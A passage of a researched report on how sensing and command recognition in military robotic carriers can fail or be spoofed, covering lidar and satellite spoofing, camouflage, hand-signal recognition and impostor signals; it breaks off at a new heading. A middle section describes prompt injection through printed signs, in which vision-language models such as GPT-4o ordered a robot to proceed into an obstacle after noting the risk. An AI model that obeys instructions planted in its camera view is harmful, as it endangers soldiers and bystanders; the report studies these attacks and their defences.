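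The attacker had to know the route and the lidar model but did not need access to the vehicle's software or data. Nagata and colleagues used a lidar without protection against interference and expect newer models to resist it better.

Most earlier attacks of this type worked only in places with few distinct shapes. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), for example, reports the first real-world attack on a lidar-equipped robot's self-positioning during a long journey, and its attackers chose where to strike by finding where scan matching was weakest. The new attack also works among buildings and indoors, where the software has plenty of shapes to compare. A carrier in a desert or an open field has few distinct shapes around it, so it may also be vulnerable to the older, simpler attacks.

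The proposed defence is another consistency check, which compares the speed and direction from the lidar with those from inertial and wheel sensors. If they disagree, the software discards the lidar position, navigates by the other sensors, and restarts the lidar positioning after the attack. In simulation, this caught 97% of the attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. But the researchers acknowledge that the check is hard to tune for an unknown course, and a carrier's route is rarely known long in advance. Even after the vehicle detects an attack, its position estimate becomes less accurate the longer it has to rely on the inertial sensors.

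### Markings and disguises

Stickers and painted patterns are the best-known way to deceive a vehicle's camera. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, put a few small stickers on a road surface, and a Tesla on Autopilot steered towards the oncoming lane. The researchers had first studied the car's software in detail. Driving software has changed a great deal since then, so the test does not show how current vehicles would behave.

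Later results are mixed. A study of commercial traffic-sign recognition, summarised by daily.dev, found that some attacks from the academic literature worked 100% of the time against one function of a particular product, but did not generalise to others. One reason was that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so hiding a sign briefly may have no effect.

Xu and colleagues estimate that stickers cost under $100, compared with more than $1,000 for spoofing lidar with a laser, and an attacker who uses stickers doesn't have to be present when the vehicle arrives. Off the road, however, a carrier has no lanes or speed limits to misread. Its software mainly has to recognise people, vehicles and passable ground, and mud, shadow and foliage would change the appearance of any pattern designed to confuse it.

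A person can also avoid recognition without a specially designed pattern. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA robot meant to detect people approaching a squad. US Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider, and eight Marines tried to reach it and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. DARPA's Phil Root told Scharre that the robot detected none of the eight (retold in Task & Purpose, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*).

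This was an informal trial, and the account is a participant's recollection, not a test report. Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not indicate what the technology could do in 2023, and systems have improved since. The lasting lesson is that the software had learned from its training data what walking Marines looked like, and people who moved or looked different fell outside what it had learned. The Marines, who had no technical knowledge of the system, found this out in about a day.

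A carrier's person detector protects friendly soldiers more often than it finds enemies. Those soldiers also wear camouflage, crawl, and hold branches in front of themselves, much as the Marines did, so an army should test whether a carrier that brakes for a walking man also brakes for one lying in long grass. Other sensors may help. Lidar, for example, measures a cardboard box as a solid object even if the software doesn't detect the man inside.

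### Written signs that a vehicle obeys

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can describe a scene and choose an action, such as stopping or turning left. Because it can also read, an attacker can give it instructions by placing text in front of the camera, which researchers call prompt injection. According to *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025), robots controlled by these models treat instructions written on a wall as legitimate commands.

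Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed signs on a small robotic car indoors. A second robotic car blocked its way, so the correct response was to stop. The researchers put a sign with an instruction to proceed either on the obstacle or beside the route, and photographed the scene from the car's camera in varied light and positions. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL (whose weights anyone can download), and counted how often each produced a command to proceed.

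| Condition | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| Sign on the car ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Sign beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

These percentages count the model's answers, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o noted that the car might hit something if it moved forward, then told it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. In a separate simulation, the model controlled a drone from start to finish. When there was no sign, it landed on a clear roof every time, but when a roof covered in debris carried a sign saying it was safe, the model chose that roof in 92% of runs.

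GPT-4o was easier to deceive than InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading ability. Models that read better may therefore be easier to deceive, unless developers also train them to ignore such instructions. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

The attackers knew the car's task and its model's standing instructions, and they could test signs on the model beforehand. Without this preparation, signs often failed. In one street scene, the model ignored two plain signs because pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed one of them after the attackers changed its colours. In the drone task, well-chosen words in ordinary colours deceived GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the attackers also optimised the colours. An enemy might be able to practise in the same way after capturing a carrier, or after finding out that its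 maker uses a commercial model.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested similar signs on a robot that sorts objects, using 20 attack texts in three arrangements of the scene. Warning the model about such text stopped 75–100% of attacks, depending on the model, and a second step that verified the plan stopped 85–100%. Covering all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack.

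Covering text would also remove a genuine sign that warns of mines, which matters more for a carrier than for a sorting robot. The army could have the software pass warnings to the operator as information, while the vehicle takes orders only through the authenticated command link. Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication can solve the problem on public streets, where a car may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered. Only a few known people may command a squad's carrier, so this objection applies much less to it.

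It would also help to have a simple rule outside the model that makes the drive controls block forward movement when the lidar detects a solid object ahead, whatever the model outputs. Such a rule would probably have prevented a collision in Burbano and colleagues' indoor test. It would not help against a sign that makes the vehicle stop, and *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes research in which false but plausible warnings could keep a robot stationary. For instance, an enemy could put up a false minefield sign, though this would also stop many human drivers.

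None of these signs can control a carrier that responds only to radio control, such as the S-MET that soldiers have now. The danger applies to future vehicles that use a vision-language model to plan their movement.

### When several sensors help, and when they don't

Sensor fusion makes spoofing harder if the sensors fail for different reasons. The table lists checks inferred from the attacks above. Nobody appears to have tested the whole set on a military carrier.

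| False input | What could contradict it | When the check may fail |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite position | Wheel and inertial sensors | The position drifts slowly, or the wheels slip |
| False wall in lidar data | Camera or radar | It is dark or smoky, or the software gives priority to lidar |
| Object hidden from lidar | Camera or radar | The same conditions apply |
| Shifted lidar position | Wheel and inertial sensors | The attack lasts a long time |
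| Disguised person | Lidar or a heat-sensing camera | Vegetation or another cover hides the person from both |
| Written order to proceed | Lidar, with a rule that blocks movement | Nothing solid is in the way |

Rough ground weakens several of these checks. In the worked example, the wheel measurement exposed the false satellite distance because its uncertainty was only 1 m. In deep mud, a well-designed system would raise that uncertainty, perhaps to 10 m. The expected spread would then be √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4 m, and the same 15 m gap would be only 1.4 standard deviations. The software would accept the false distance and, by the usual weighting, estimate that the carrier had travelled almost 39 m when it had really travelled about 25 m. A spoofer could therefore succeed with the same false signal by waiting until the carrier reached mud.

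Vegetation causes a similar problem for obstacle detection. A car on a road can treat almost any solid shape ahead as an obstacle, but a carrier that did the same in a field would stop for every clump of tall grass. It has to decide which shapes it can push through, and that depends on recognition, which the Marines defeated. A rule that blocks movement whenever the lidar detects an object would also need exceptions for grass, and each exception gives an attacker somewhere to hide an obstacle.

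A carrier moving at 5 km/h can stop within a short distance, which gives its cameras time to find an object that the lidar missed, but its low speed also gives an attacker more time to aim. Sato and colleagues assumed a flat road, so their device could follow a lidar only from side to side, and a carrier that pitches over rocks would be harder to hit. But they expect that adding vertical tracking would not be difficult for a slow vehicle.

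Fusion fails most clearly when one sensor outweighs the others. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces several lidar attacks from the sensor to a crash and finds that they succeed when lidar dominates the fusion. An ordinary camera contributes little at night, so lidar may dominate even in a vehicle that has both. Smoke can degrade both sensors at once. Fusion can also fail when all the sensors work well. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) notes that earlier researchers misled production-quality positioning software that combined several sensors. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that such systems remain vulnerable to false positions that fit the way the vehicle normally moves.

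An enemy may also attack more than one sensor. Xu and colleagues list experiments in which sound disturbed inertial sensors, so the sensors used to check the others can also be attacked. Sato and colleagues conclude that fusion generally improves robustness but is far from sufficient, and that each added sensor costs money and may create another vulnerability. Attacking two sensors so that their false readings agree is still much harder than attacking one, particularly if one of them is a wheel sensor that the attacker can't influence from a distance.

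Before buying a carrier, an army should ask the manufacturer what the software does when two sensors disagree, and which sensor it follows at night, in smoke and in mud. The army can check part of the answer with simple tests, such as covering the camera, feeding the software a recorded false position, or driving with the wheels slipping. If the estimated position jumps, or the vehicle keeps driving towards an obstacle that only one sensor detects, the software is not properly checking the sensors against one another, even if the vehicle has many of them.

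## How a vehicle recognises hand signals

A vehicle that responds to hand signals uses its sensors to receive commands as well as to navigate. When a soldier raises an arm to halt it, the software has to detect the person, recognise that the movement is deliberate, identify the signal and stop the vehicle. Any of these steps can fail even without enemy interference.

### From a raised arm to a stopped vehicle

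A vehicle that watches for hand signals with a camera must first find the person in the image. *Gesture-Based Controls for Robots* (Elliott, Hill and Barnes, 2016), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes systems that look for skin colour or a distinctive shirt. Camouflage and gloves hide both. Other systems use a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view and helps separate a body from its background.

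The software then tracks the body, usually by estimating where the head, elbows and hands are in each new image. It can lose track of an arm that moves quickly or passes behind the soldier's back.

The software next performs **gesture spotting**, which means finding where a deliberate signal starts and ends in continuous movement. It has to tell signals from other arm movements, such as waving away insects, adjusting straps and pointing things out to other soldiers. Suppose a soldier makes one of these other movements every ten seconds on an eight-hour patrol, or 2,880 in total. If the software mistakes 1% of them for signals, the carrier receives about 29 false commands. If the soldier gives only 20 real commands, most of the commands the carrier receives are false.

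Designers can reduce false commands by requiring a deliberate start to each signal. One glove in the 2016 review used an open or closed fist to mark the beginning and end of each signal. When a kitchen robot took account of which way its user was facing, its rate of false pointing detections fell from 26% to 13%. But that check would work poorly on a carrier, because soldiers make many signals while facing away from the person they are signalling to.

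The software classifies the signal by comparing the movement with stored examples or with a statistical model of each signal. People make the same signal at different speeds, so one common method, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses the two recordings in time to match them as closely as possible. A two-second halt signal can then match a one-second example.

Finally, the software **maps the signal to a command**. The designer has to decide, for instance, whether "forward" means to keep moving until the next order or only while the soldier repeats the signal. If the soldier steps behind a tree, the vehicle drives on under the first rule but stops under the second.

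If each of these five steps worked 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, the whole sequence would work only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). A sensor on the soldier's wrist removes the need to find the right person in an image, but its software still has to detect the signal, classify it and map it to a command.

### What the Army's signals require

Taylor and colleagues studied 58 daytime signals from the US Army's manual of visual signals, choosing those for vehicle drivers, combat formations and infantry patrols. Two judges classified each signal from the manual's diagrams, so some of the decisions were subjective.

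| Property | Share of signals | What recognition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Involves movement | 70.2% | Tracking over time |
| The signaller does not face the recipient | 52.6% | Recognising the signal from the side or from behind |
| Uses both arms | 48.2% | A view of both arms, or a sensor on each |
| Includes movement towards or away from the recipient | 43.9% | Measuring depth |
| Uses the hand or fingers to convey meaning | 36.8% | Fine detail |
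| Refers to another body part or to equipment | 22.8% | Locating the helmet, for example |
| Changes meaning with context | 17.2% | Knowing what the squad is doing |

Soldiers hold roughly 30% of hand signals still, including those for "halt", so software that responds only to movement could miss the most important order. The same arm movement means "slow down" in one situation and "speed up" in another. Units also invent their own signals, which a carrier would have to learn.

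A designer could avoid many of these problems with a new set of signals that a computer can easily tell apart. But soldiers would then have to remember one set for the carrier and another for signalling to each other, which removes much of the reason for using hand signals.

### Recognition with a phone on the wrist

Besides darkness and obstructions, Taylor and colleagues noted that a soldier can't easily tell where a vehicle camera's field of view ends. He might signal from just outside it and not know why the carrier didn't respond. The team instead chose a phone worn on the wrist, which avoided this problem but could track only one arm and none of the fingers.

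The phone measured acceleration, rotation and the local magnetic field about 50 times a second, and software used these measurements to calculate its path through the air. Small errors built up quickly, so when a user's hand returned to its starting point, the calculated path could end as much as a metre away. The software therefore gave more weight to the phone's orientation than to its position.

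The software then compared the path with about a dozen stored examples of each signal. For each signal, it divided the distance to the nearest example by the distance between the two least similar examples, and it chose the signal with the lowest score. Suppose the two least similar examples of "stop" are 10 units apart, and those of "left" are 5 units apart. A new movement that is 6 units from the nearest "stop" and 4 from the nearest "left" scores 0.6 for "stop" and 0.8 for "left", so the software chooses "stop" even though the movement was closer to a "left". This method allows for signals that people make in varied ways, but the software may also mistake similar signals for them.

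In the laboratory test, 13 people made five signals a total of 1,688 times.

| Signal made | Recognised correctly | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 98.5% | Read as "stop" (1%) |
| Stop | 98.1% | Read as "forward" (2%) |
| Forward | 97.2% | Not recognised (2%) |
| Follow | 92.2% | Read as "forward" or "stop" (3% each) |
| Left | 58.7% | Read as "stop" (38%) |

Overall accuracy was 88.9%, but "left" was recognised much less accurately than the other four signals, which together reached about 96.5%. The Army's signal for a left turn uses the left arm, where the prototype had no sensor, so the team substituted a mirror image of the right turn. Recognition then depended heavily on how the user held the phone at the start. Accuracy for "left" rose to 78% when four users began with the arm at a slightly different angle.

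Which signals the software confuses matters as much as how often it confuses them. When the software reported "stop", the person had signalled something else more than a quarter of the time, nearly always "left". A carrier with this fault would often halt for no reason, which is a nuisance on a training ground and dangerous under enemy drones. Reading "stop" as "forward" is a worse error but was much rarer, occurring in about seven of the 368 "stop" signals.

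These results probably overstate how well the system works. Most of the users were software engineers, and users held the phone in the hand and repeated each signal at least 25 times before moving on to the next. The test therefore measured how well the software classified signals, but hardly tested whether it could detect them during a patrol. The software treated a burst of acceleration as the start of a signal, so it recognised brisk movements better than casual ones. A tired soldier may signal less briskly, and one who runs or drops to the ground could produce a burst without signalling.

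All the data also came from one place, with a single calibration of the phone's sensors. The magnetic field varies from place to place, and a rifle or a steel vehicle might disturb it further. When the team connected the phone to the rGator outdoors, recognition was generally better than in the laboratory, but the demonstrator had practised more than the test users and the team collected little data.

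### Cameras in the laboratory and in the field

According to the 2016 review, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a camera system to recognise the signals that direct aircraft on the ground, and it correctly identified 75.37% of them from a set of 24. Another team reported 99%, but with only eight signals. Both teams worked in favourable laboratory conditions, with controlled lighting, a clear background and people who stood still at a suitable distance.

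The two systems differed in more than the number of signals, so comparing them can't show how much the larger set contributed. The review's results for a single glove are a better guide. Its accuracy fell from 94% with 10 commands to 91.7% with 12 and 86.5% with 14. Elliott and colleagues advise particular care over how easily the software can tell signals apart when a robot needs more than five to seven. A squad could start with a small set of signals for its carrier, such as "halt", "follow" and "forward", and use a controller for everything else.

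Field conditions add problems that the laboratory tests excluded. Trees and bushes block the view. Smoke, fog and darkness hide the signaller, though an infrared or thermal camera can help. Other squad members may walk into the picture, so the software has to pick out the signaller. Bright clothing or a special marker would help it do so, but would also make the signaller an easier target.

Hand signals are hard to recognise when the soldier is too far from the camera or too close to it. A hypothetical camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes images 1,920 pixels wide. At 10 m, a hand 10 cm wide covers about 17 pixels. At 50 m it covers about three, far too few to show the fingers, while a raised forearm and hand still cover perhaps 15. Large arm signals may therefore work at distances where finger signals can't. A zoom lens would restore the detail but narrow the view, so the vehicle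 would have to aim the camera at the soldier. Without zoom, the view at 1 m is only about 1.2 m wide, too narrow for a soldier's outstretched arms.

Accuracy also depends on who is signalling. Most of the systems in the review were trained on a small number of people in good conditions, and may be less accurate with anyone else. An army should therefore test a carrier with soldiers who were not in its training data, in full equipment and when they are tired.

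Image-recognition software has improved a great deal since 2016, so 75% is not necessarily the limit for a carrier bought today. Newer software might detect an arm in a dark or cluttered image, but it still can't detect one hidden behind a tree.

### What soldiers did with gloves

Gloves with motion sensors have had more realistic tests. *Utilizing Glove-Based Gestures and a Tactile Vest Display for Covert Communications* (Elliott, Skinner and colleagues, 2014) reports a field trial with 31 soldiers, 12 of them bomb-disposal specialists with long experience of robots. The soldiers drove a small tracked robot around several short courses, once with a glove and once with a handheld controller. With the glove, they tilted the hand to drive forwards or backwards and bent a finger to turn.

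Soldiers made more major driving errors with the glove, averaging 0.36 per task against 0.22 with the handheld controller. The difference in overall time was not statistically significant, but the glove was slower on average in all seven runs, by 11% to 60%. Soldiers also found the glove more tiring and frustrating. They rated "stop" the hardest of the five driving commands to give, and several wanted a pause function so that they could relax their hand.

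In another part of the trial, the glove sent signals to a vest that vibrated in a different pattern for each. Soldiers moving ahead of their leader noticed all the vest signals, but only 88% of ordinary hand signals on an obstacle course and 84% on a walk through woods. They also noticed the vest signals about twice as fast.

The 100% figure, however, leaves out some failures. Two of the four glove signals did not work for five of the first ten soldiers, and the researchers left those results blank. The figure therefore shows that soldiers could feel the vest, but not that the glove recognised every signal. Soldiers also did not always understand the signals they noticed. On the obstacle course, they correctly identified 87% of the vest signals they noticed and 95% of the hand signals, but this difference was not statistically significant.

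The hand-signal results are a useful benchmark for a carrier with a camera. Trained soldiers missed between one in eight and one in six signals, largely because the signaller was behind them and they had to turn round to look. A carrier with only a forward-facing camera would have the same difficulty, and it would not glance back from habit as soldiers do.

*Wearable Concepts for Gesture-Based Robot Control* (Hartnett, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) describes a later trial of an improved glove with 24 soldiers from an officer training school. The soldiers drove a robot through an obstacle course, steering by video, and then touched a target with its mechanical arm.

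| Measure | Glove | Gamepad |
|---|---|---|
| Average driving time | 96.7 s | 76.7 s |
| Average time to move the arm to the target | 41.3 s | 55.0 s |
| Average distance from the target's centre | 6.4 cm | 3.4 cm |

The glove suited the mechanical arm better than the wheels, probably because the arm copied the movements of the soldier's index finger. The glove was quicker than the gamepad but less accurate, and the number of collisions did not differ significantly between the two. Nine soldiers preferred the gamepad, eight the glove, and one had no preference. Many already knew the gamepad from video games, so more practice with the glove might narrow the gap.

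This glove still depended on a radio. A cable connected it to a smartphone, which sent the commands to the robot, and soldiers used the phone's screen to switch between driving, moving the arm and locking the controls. The robot lost its wireless connection several times because of a power fault. The researchers stopped the clock each time, so the driving times exclude delays that would have affected a real mission.

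Both trials tested how well soldiers could steer with a glove, using finger and hand positions that engineers had chosen for driving. They provide little evidence of how reliably a carrier would recognise the Army's standard arm signals.

### Demonstrations and fielded vehicles

Robots have obeyed military hand signals in demonstrations since at least 2009, when The Register's *'WALL-E' robot grunt obeys military hand signals* described a small PackBot robot from Brown University that used a depth camera to recognise "follow", "halt", "wait" and "door breach". According to Elliott and colleagues' review, researchers had also demonstrated camera control of a robotic mule by 2016, and had run outdoor tests of a glove that could pause and restart a robot and give it simple driving commands.

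Some apparently successful trials did not test whether software could recognise gestures. In one experiment from the review, 30 people, 21 of them on active military duty, worked with a robot on a room-clearing task. They finished faster and with less effort when they used speech and gestures than when they used a tablet, but an experimenter was controlling the robot's movements behind the scenes. The experiment suggests that speech and gesture control would be useful, but it does not show that software can recognise the commands.

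This record ends in 2018. It includes demonstrations and trials on research robots, but no confirmation that any army had fielded a carrier that accepts hand signals, and it is too old to show whether one has by 2026. The S-MET that American soldiers have now is radio-controlled. If a manufacturer offers hand signals today, the buyer should ask for outdoor results at the distances the squad will use. Those results should list missed signals, signals mistaken for others, and the number of false commands per hour, because a single accuracy figure can hide all three.

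### Jamming resistance and proof of identity

Cameras and worn sensors fail in different circumstances, as the comparison below shows.

| Question | Camera on the vehicle | Sensor on the soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need a clear view? | Yes | No, but the soldier must be within radio range |
| Does it work in darkness and smoke? | Only with suitable cameras | Yes |
| Can other soldiers confuse it? | Yes | It registers only its wearer's movements |
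| Can an enemy jam it by radio? | No | Yes |
| Can the soldier stay behind cover? | No, the vehicle has to see him | Often, if he has room to move his arm |
| Can the vehicle check who sent the order? | Not from the signal itself | It can check which device sent it |

A camera needs no radio, so a soldier can halt the carrier with a hand signal even while an enemy is jamming every frequency the squad uses. Elliott and colleagues say in their review that this could be the deciding reason to use a camera in some military situations. However, the soldier has to stand where the camera can see him, and the enemy may see him there too.

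A camera image doesn't show whether someone is authorised to give a signal, and anyone can learn the signals from a published manual. A worn sensor can use an authenticated link, but the link identifies the device, not the person wearing it.

A carrier could use both, taking ordinary commands from the wrist sensor and switching to the camera when jamming cuts the link. But an enemy with a jammer could then choose when the carrier relies on the camera, which, unlike the wrist sensor, can't distinguish his signals from the squad's.

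## Whether an enemy's hand signals could command the vehicle

An enemy could command a carrier by making the right arm movement in view of its camera, if the carrier accepts signals from anyone. This would not work on a carrier that takes orders only by radio, such as today's S-MET. Some designs are meant to check who is signalling, and the protection they give depends on how well the check works outdoors at the distances a squad keeps. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from laboratories, simulations and civilian vehicles.

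### Five conditions for a false signal

An enemy's signal moves the vehicle only if it meets all of these conditions.

1. **The sensor registers the signal.** A camera on the vehicle needs a clear view of the enemy's arm, which usually puts him within sight of the squad too. A wrist sensor registers only its wearer.
2. **The software recognises it.** An enemy can practise the Army's published signals, but he would have to watch a unit to learn its own.
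3. **The software attributes it to an authorised person.** Many designs have no such step and treat any recognised signal as an order.
4. **The current mode allows it.** A carrier that an operator is driving remotely may ignore gestures altogether.
5. **The vehicle carries it out.** An obstacle ahead, an emergency stop or a contrary order from the operator can still prevent the movement.

The table follows a stranger who makes the correct signal. It rests on reasoning about each design.

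| Design | Condition that stops the stranger | How he could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control only | Sensor | Not by gesture |
| Camera without an identity check | None, if gesture control is on | He signals |
| Camera with a face check | Attribution | He signals while an authorised soldier is also in view |
| Camera that looks for a uniform | Attribution | He wears the uniform |
| Authenticated wrist sensor | Sensor | He takes the device from a soldier |
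| Camera that takes over when the radio fails | Mode | He jams the radio first |

### Why an accurate classifier doesn't help

A classifier identifies which signal someone is making without checking who that person is. If it recognises a soldier's "forward" 98% of the time, it will recognise an enemy's equally good "forward" about as often. Improving the classifier's accuracy therefore makes the carrier more useful to the squad but also easier for an impostor to command.

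Unlike an authenticated radio command, an arm signal has no secret key or sequence number, so anyone who has seen it can repeat it.

Some research on driverless cars deliberately ignores the identity of the person gesturing. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a method that finds the person directing traffic and reduces the image to a body pose, without using the person's appearance, so it can work with any traffic controller. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) treats a pedestrian's gestures as instructions whether or not the pedestrian has any authority. This may suit a public street, where a car has to cooperate with strangers, but a squad's carrier needs to take into account who is signalling and whether they have the authority to command it.

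### A face check on a flying drone

In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026) tested an identity check on a small indoor drone. Their software built a template from 20 images of the operator's face, compared each new face with it, and accepted hand gestures only while the match was close enough.

On still images, at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the check wrongly rejected the operator 0.32% of the time and wrongly accepted other people just as often. In flight, at the same threshold, it rejected the operator in 7.3% of video frames. Blur, video compression and changing light may all have contributed, but the researchers did not separate their effects.

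The flights used a stricter threshold for accepting someone as the operator, because wrongly accepting a stranger gives him control, while wrongly rejecting the operator only means he has to repeat a gesture. The stricter check rejected the operator in 35.1% of frames. Keeping access open until there were three poor matches in a row reduced this to 19.3%. But over 20 trials, the software with this rule also accepted an impostor in 5.6% of the frames that showed one, compared with none without the rule.

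The check worked only at close range. In a test on the ground, it accepted the operator in 80–95% of frames at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 m, in 37% at 1.75 m, and in almost none at 2 m or more. A better camera would extend this range, but a carrier may have to identify a soldier wearing a helmet and perhaps face paint at 20 or 50 m.

The software checked that the operator's face was in the picture and that someone's hand was making a gesture, but not that the hand belonged to the operator. No camera upgrade would fix this. If a squad leader glanced back at a carrier with this check while an enemy behind him signalled "forward", the carrier could accept the order. Salih and colleagues call linking the hand to its owner the most valuable next step. They designed the check to prevent accidents with bystanders and say it is not a security mechanism. It doesn't test whether a face is live, so a photograph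 might pass.

### How often ordinary movements trigger a command

Pedestrians, like soldiers on patrol, often move their hands without meaning to signal. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) gives the example of adjusting clothing. *Gesture Matters* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than 2% of pedestrians use an explicit gesture before crossing a road.

Suppose a carrier's software decides every two seconds whether someone is signalling, or 1,800 times an hour. If 0.1% of these decisions wrongly produce a command:

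1,800 × 0.001 = 1.8 false commands an hour

Now add an identity check that wrongly passes 1% of them:

1.8 × 0.01 = 0.018 false commands an hour, or one every 56 hours or so

This works only if the two errors are independent and the movements come from people without authority. If an authorised soldier's tug at a strap is mistaken for a signal, the identity check correctly passes him and the false command goes through. If he makes half of the movements that trigger false commands, the total is 0.9 an hour from him plus 0.009 from everyone else, or about 0.91, so the check only halves the rate. A carrier in follow mode points its camera at its leader for most of the patrol, so the leader's share could be well above half. Requiring a deliberate start to each signal would reduce his false commands.

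Authorising more people also weakens the check. Suppose the carrier compares each stranger with nine enrolled soldiers and has a 1% chance of a false match with each. If those chances are independent, the stranger passes about 8.6% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹), and the rate of false commands with no authorised people in view rises from 0.018 to about 0.16 an hour, or roughly one every six hours.

None of these rates predicts how often a deliberate attack would succeed, because an enemy makes the correct signal on purpose and can try again if it fails. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, he would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, which would take five minutes at one every three seconds. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a uniform check might accept a man in a captured uniform almost every time and never accept one in the wrong uniform.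 An army should therefore test the check with people who are trying to defeat it, as well as with random passers-by.

### Movements and clothing designed to mislead

An enemy who wanted to give a command without the squad noticing could try an adversarial example made with the body, a movement that looks innocent to a soldier but that the classifier labels "forward".

Researchers have studied such attacks on software that recognises actions from the positions of a person's joints. According to *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020), a person can reproduce an altered movement only if bone lengths stay roughly the same, joint angles change only slightly, and the speed stays within limits. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports successful attacks on several kinds of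 recogniser, using three datasets, and tests whether people notice the change. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Shum, 2026) describes an attack, tested on two datasets, that avoids the noise of earlier methods, so the false movements still look natural.

These attacks alter recorded movements by computer. An enemy in a field would have to perform the altered movement himself, and the carrier's camera would have to measure his joints accurately enough to pick up the small change, which may be difficult. In Salih and colleagues' flights, the software misjudged the operator's little finger so badly that it read about a third of the "back" gestures as "left". Errors that large could obscure the small change an attack relies on, although they also cause false commands on their own.

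Clothing has the advantage that the wearer doesn't have to move precisely. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested T-shirts in a driving simulator. The shirts were printed with a red flower that concealed a pattern designed to make a car's software detect a stop sign. They ran each arrangement ten times and counted the runs in which the car stopped because it had detected a stop sign.

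| Shirts | One person, standing or walking | Two people standing | Two people walking beside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Flower with hidden pattern | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

In the two-person arrangements, each person wore half of the picture, because one shirt was too small to have an effect. Walking kept the picture in the camera's view longer. The software also reported extra stop signs when one person wore the picture, but those errors never lasted long enough to stop the car.

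The results don't show that the hidden pattern was necessary. With only ten runs each, the difference between five stops and three could easily be chance. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that printing an ordinary red flower could produce some of the effect. They also had to choose their target carefully, because only one of the 27 driving programs available to them obeyed stop signs properly.

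A carrier in a wood has no reason to look for stop signs, so this attack would not transfer directly. Its dependence on time suggests requiring a signal to last a second or more before the carrier obeys it. This should protect against brief misreadings, whether or not an enemy causes them, but it would not stop someone who holds up the correct signal.

### Blocking a genuine command

Blocking a real "stop" may help an enemy as much as sending a false "forward". One way to do this is to add a second signaller. Salih and colleagues' software tracked only one hand at a time, so another person's raised hand could in principle replace the operator's, though they did not test this. A carrier that tracks several people would need a rule for contradictory signals. Stopping is probably the safest, but it lets anyone who contradicts the leader halt the carrier.

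Radio interference can block signals from a worn sensor even if it doesn't affect the command link. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) describes such an attack on an armband that recognises gestures from the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. Interference from 1 m away cut the armband's accuracy from 97.8% to 58.3% and made it register the attacker's chosen gesture 25.2% of the time. The attack had some effect from up to 5 m away.

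This was a physical attack on a consumer device, but in controlled conditions and by an attacker with full knowledge of the recognition model. An enemy within 5 m of a soldier has simpler options. The result still matters for the design of worn sensors because the interference enters before the device sends its message, so the armband could sign the corrupted gesture with a genuine key and the vehicle would accept it. According to the same paper, shielding and software that detects interference might restore accuracy to more than 85%.

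Researchers have also carried out physical attacks on systems that recognise gestures from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, credits the first to a project called WiAdv, which transmitted signals that imitated the effect of a moving body. A squad that wants to limit its radio emissions is unlikely to use Wi-Fi to read gestures, so cameras and wrist sensors are a greater concern for a carrier's designer.

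### Driverless cars and traffic officers

Driverless cars face a similar problem on public roads, where a police officer's arm signal can override a traffic light. So far, cars ignoring genuine signals are better documented than cars obeying fake ones. William White, a police lieutenant in Austin, Texas, told PERF, an American police research organisation, that in 2023 and 2024 Cruise's driverless cars kept approaching motorcycle officers who were directing traffic, until the officers feared for their safety.

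*When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that some robotaxis in commercial service can now respond to traffic police, according to an independent review by the testing company TÜV Süd. The review covered procedures for emergency services, and the paper's account of it doesn't suggest that anyone tried to deceive the cars.

In a 2019 demonstration, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals at a junction where the traffic lights were out. According to Digital Trends, it did so partly because it had detected that the lights weren't working. Someone posing as an officer might therefore have found it harder to direct the car where the lights were working, though the demonstration didn't test this.

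A carrier could use context in a similar way, for example by accepting "forward" only if the rest of the squad is already moving. An enemy could then exploit the signal only while the squad is moving, but the rule would also stop a leader from sending the carrier ahead of the squad.

There appears to be no published experiment on attacking a car's reading of a traffic officer's signals. The closest work targets other parts of the problem. For example, an attack by Burbano and colleagues adds a police force's name to a civilian car so that an AI model will identify it as a patrol car.

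### Evidence from combat

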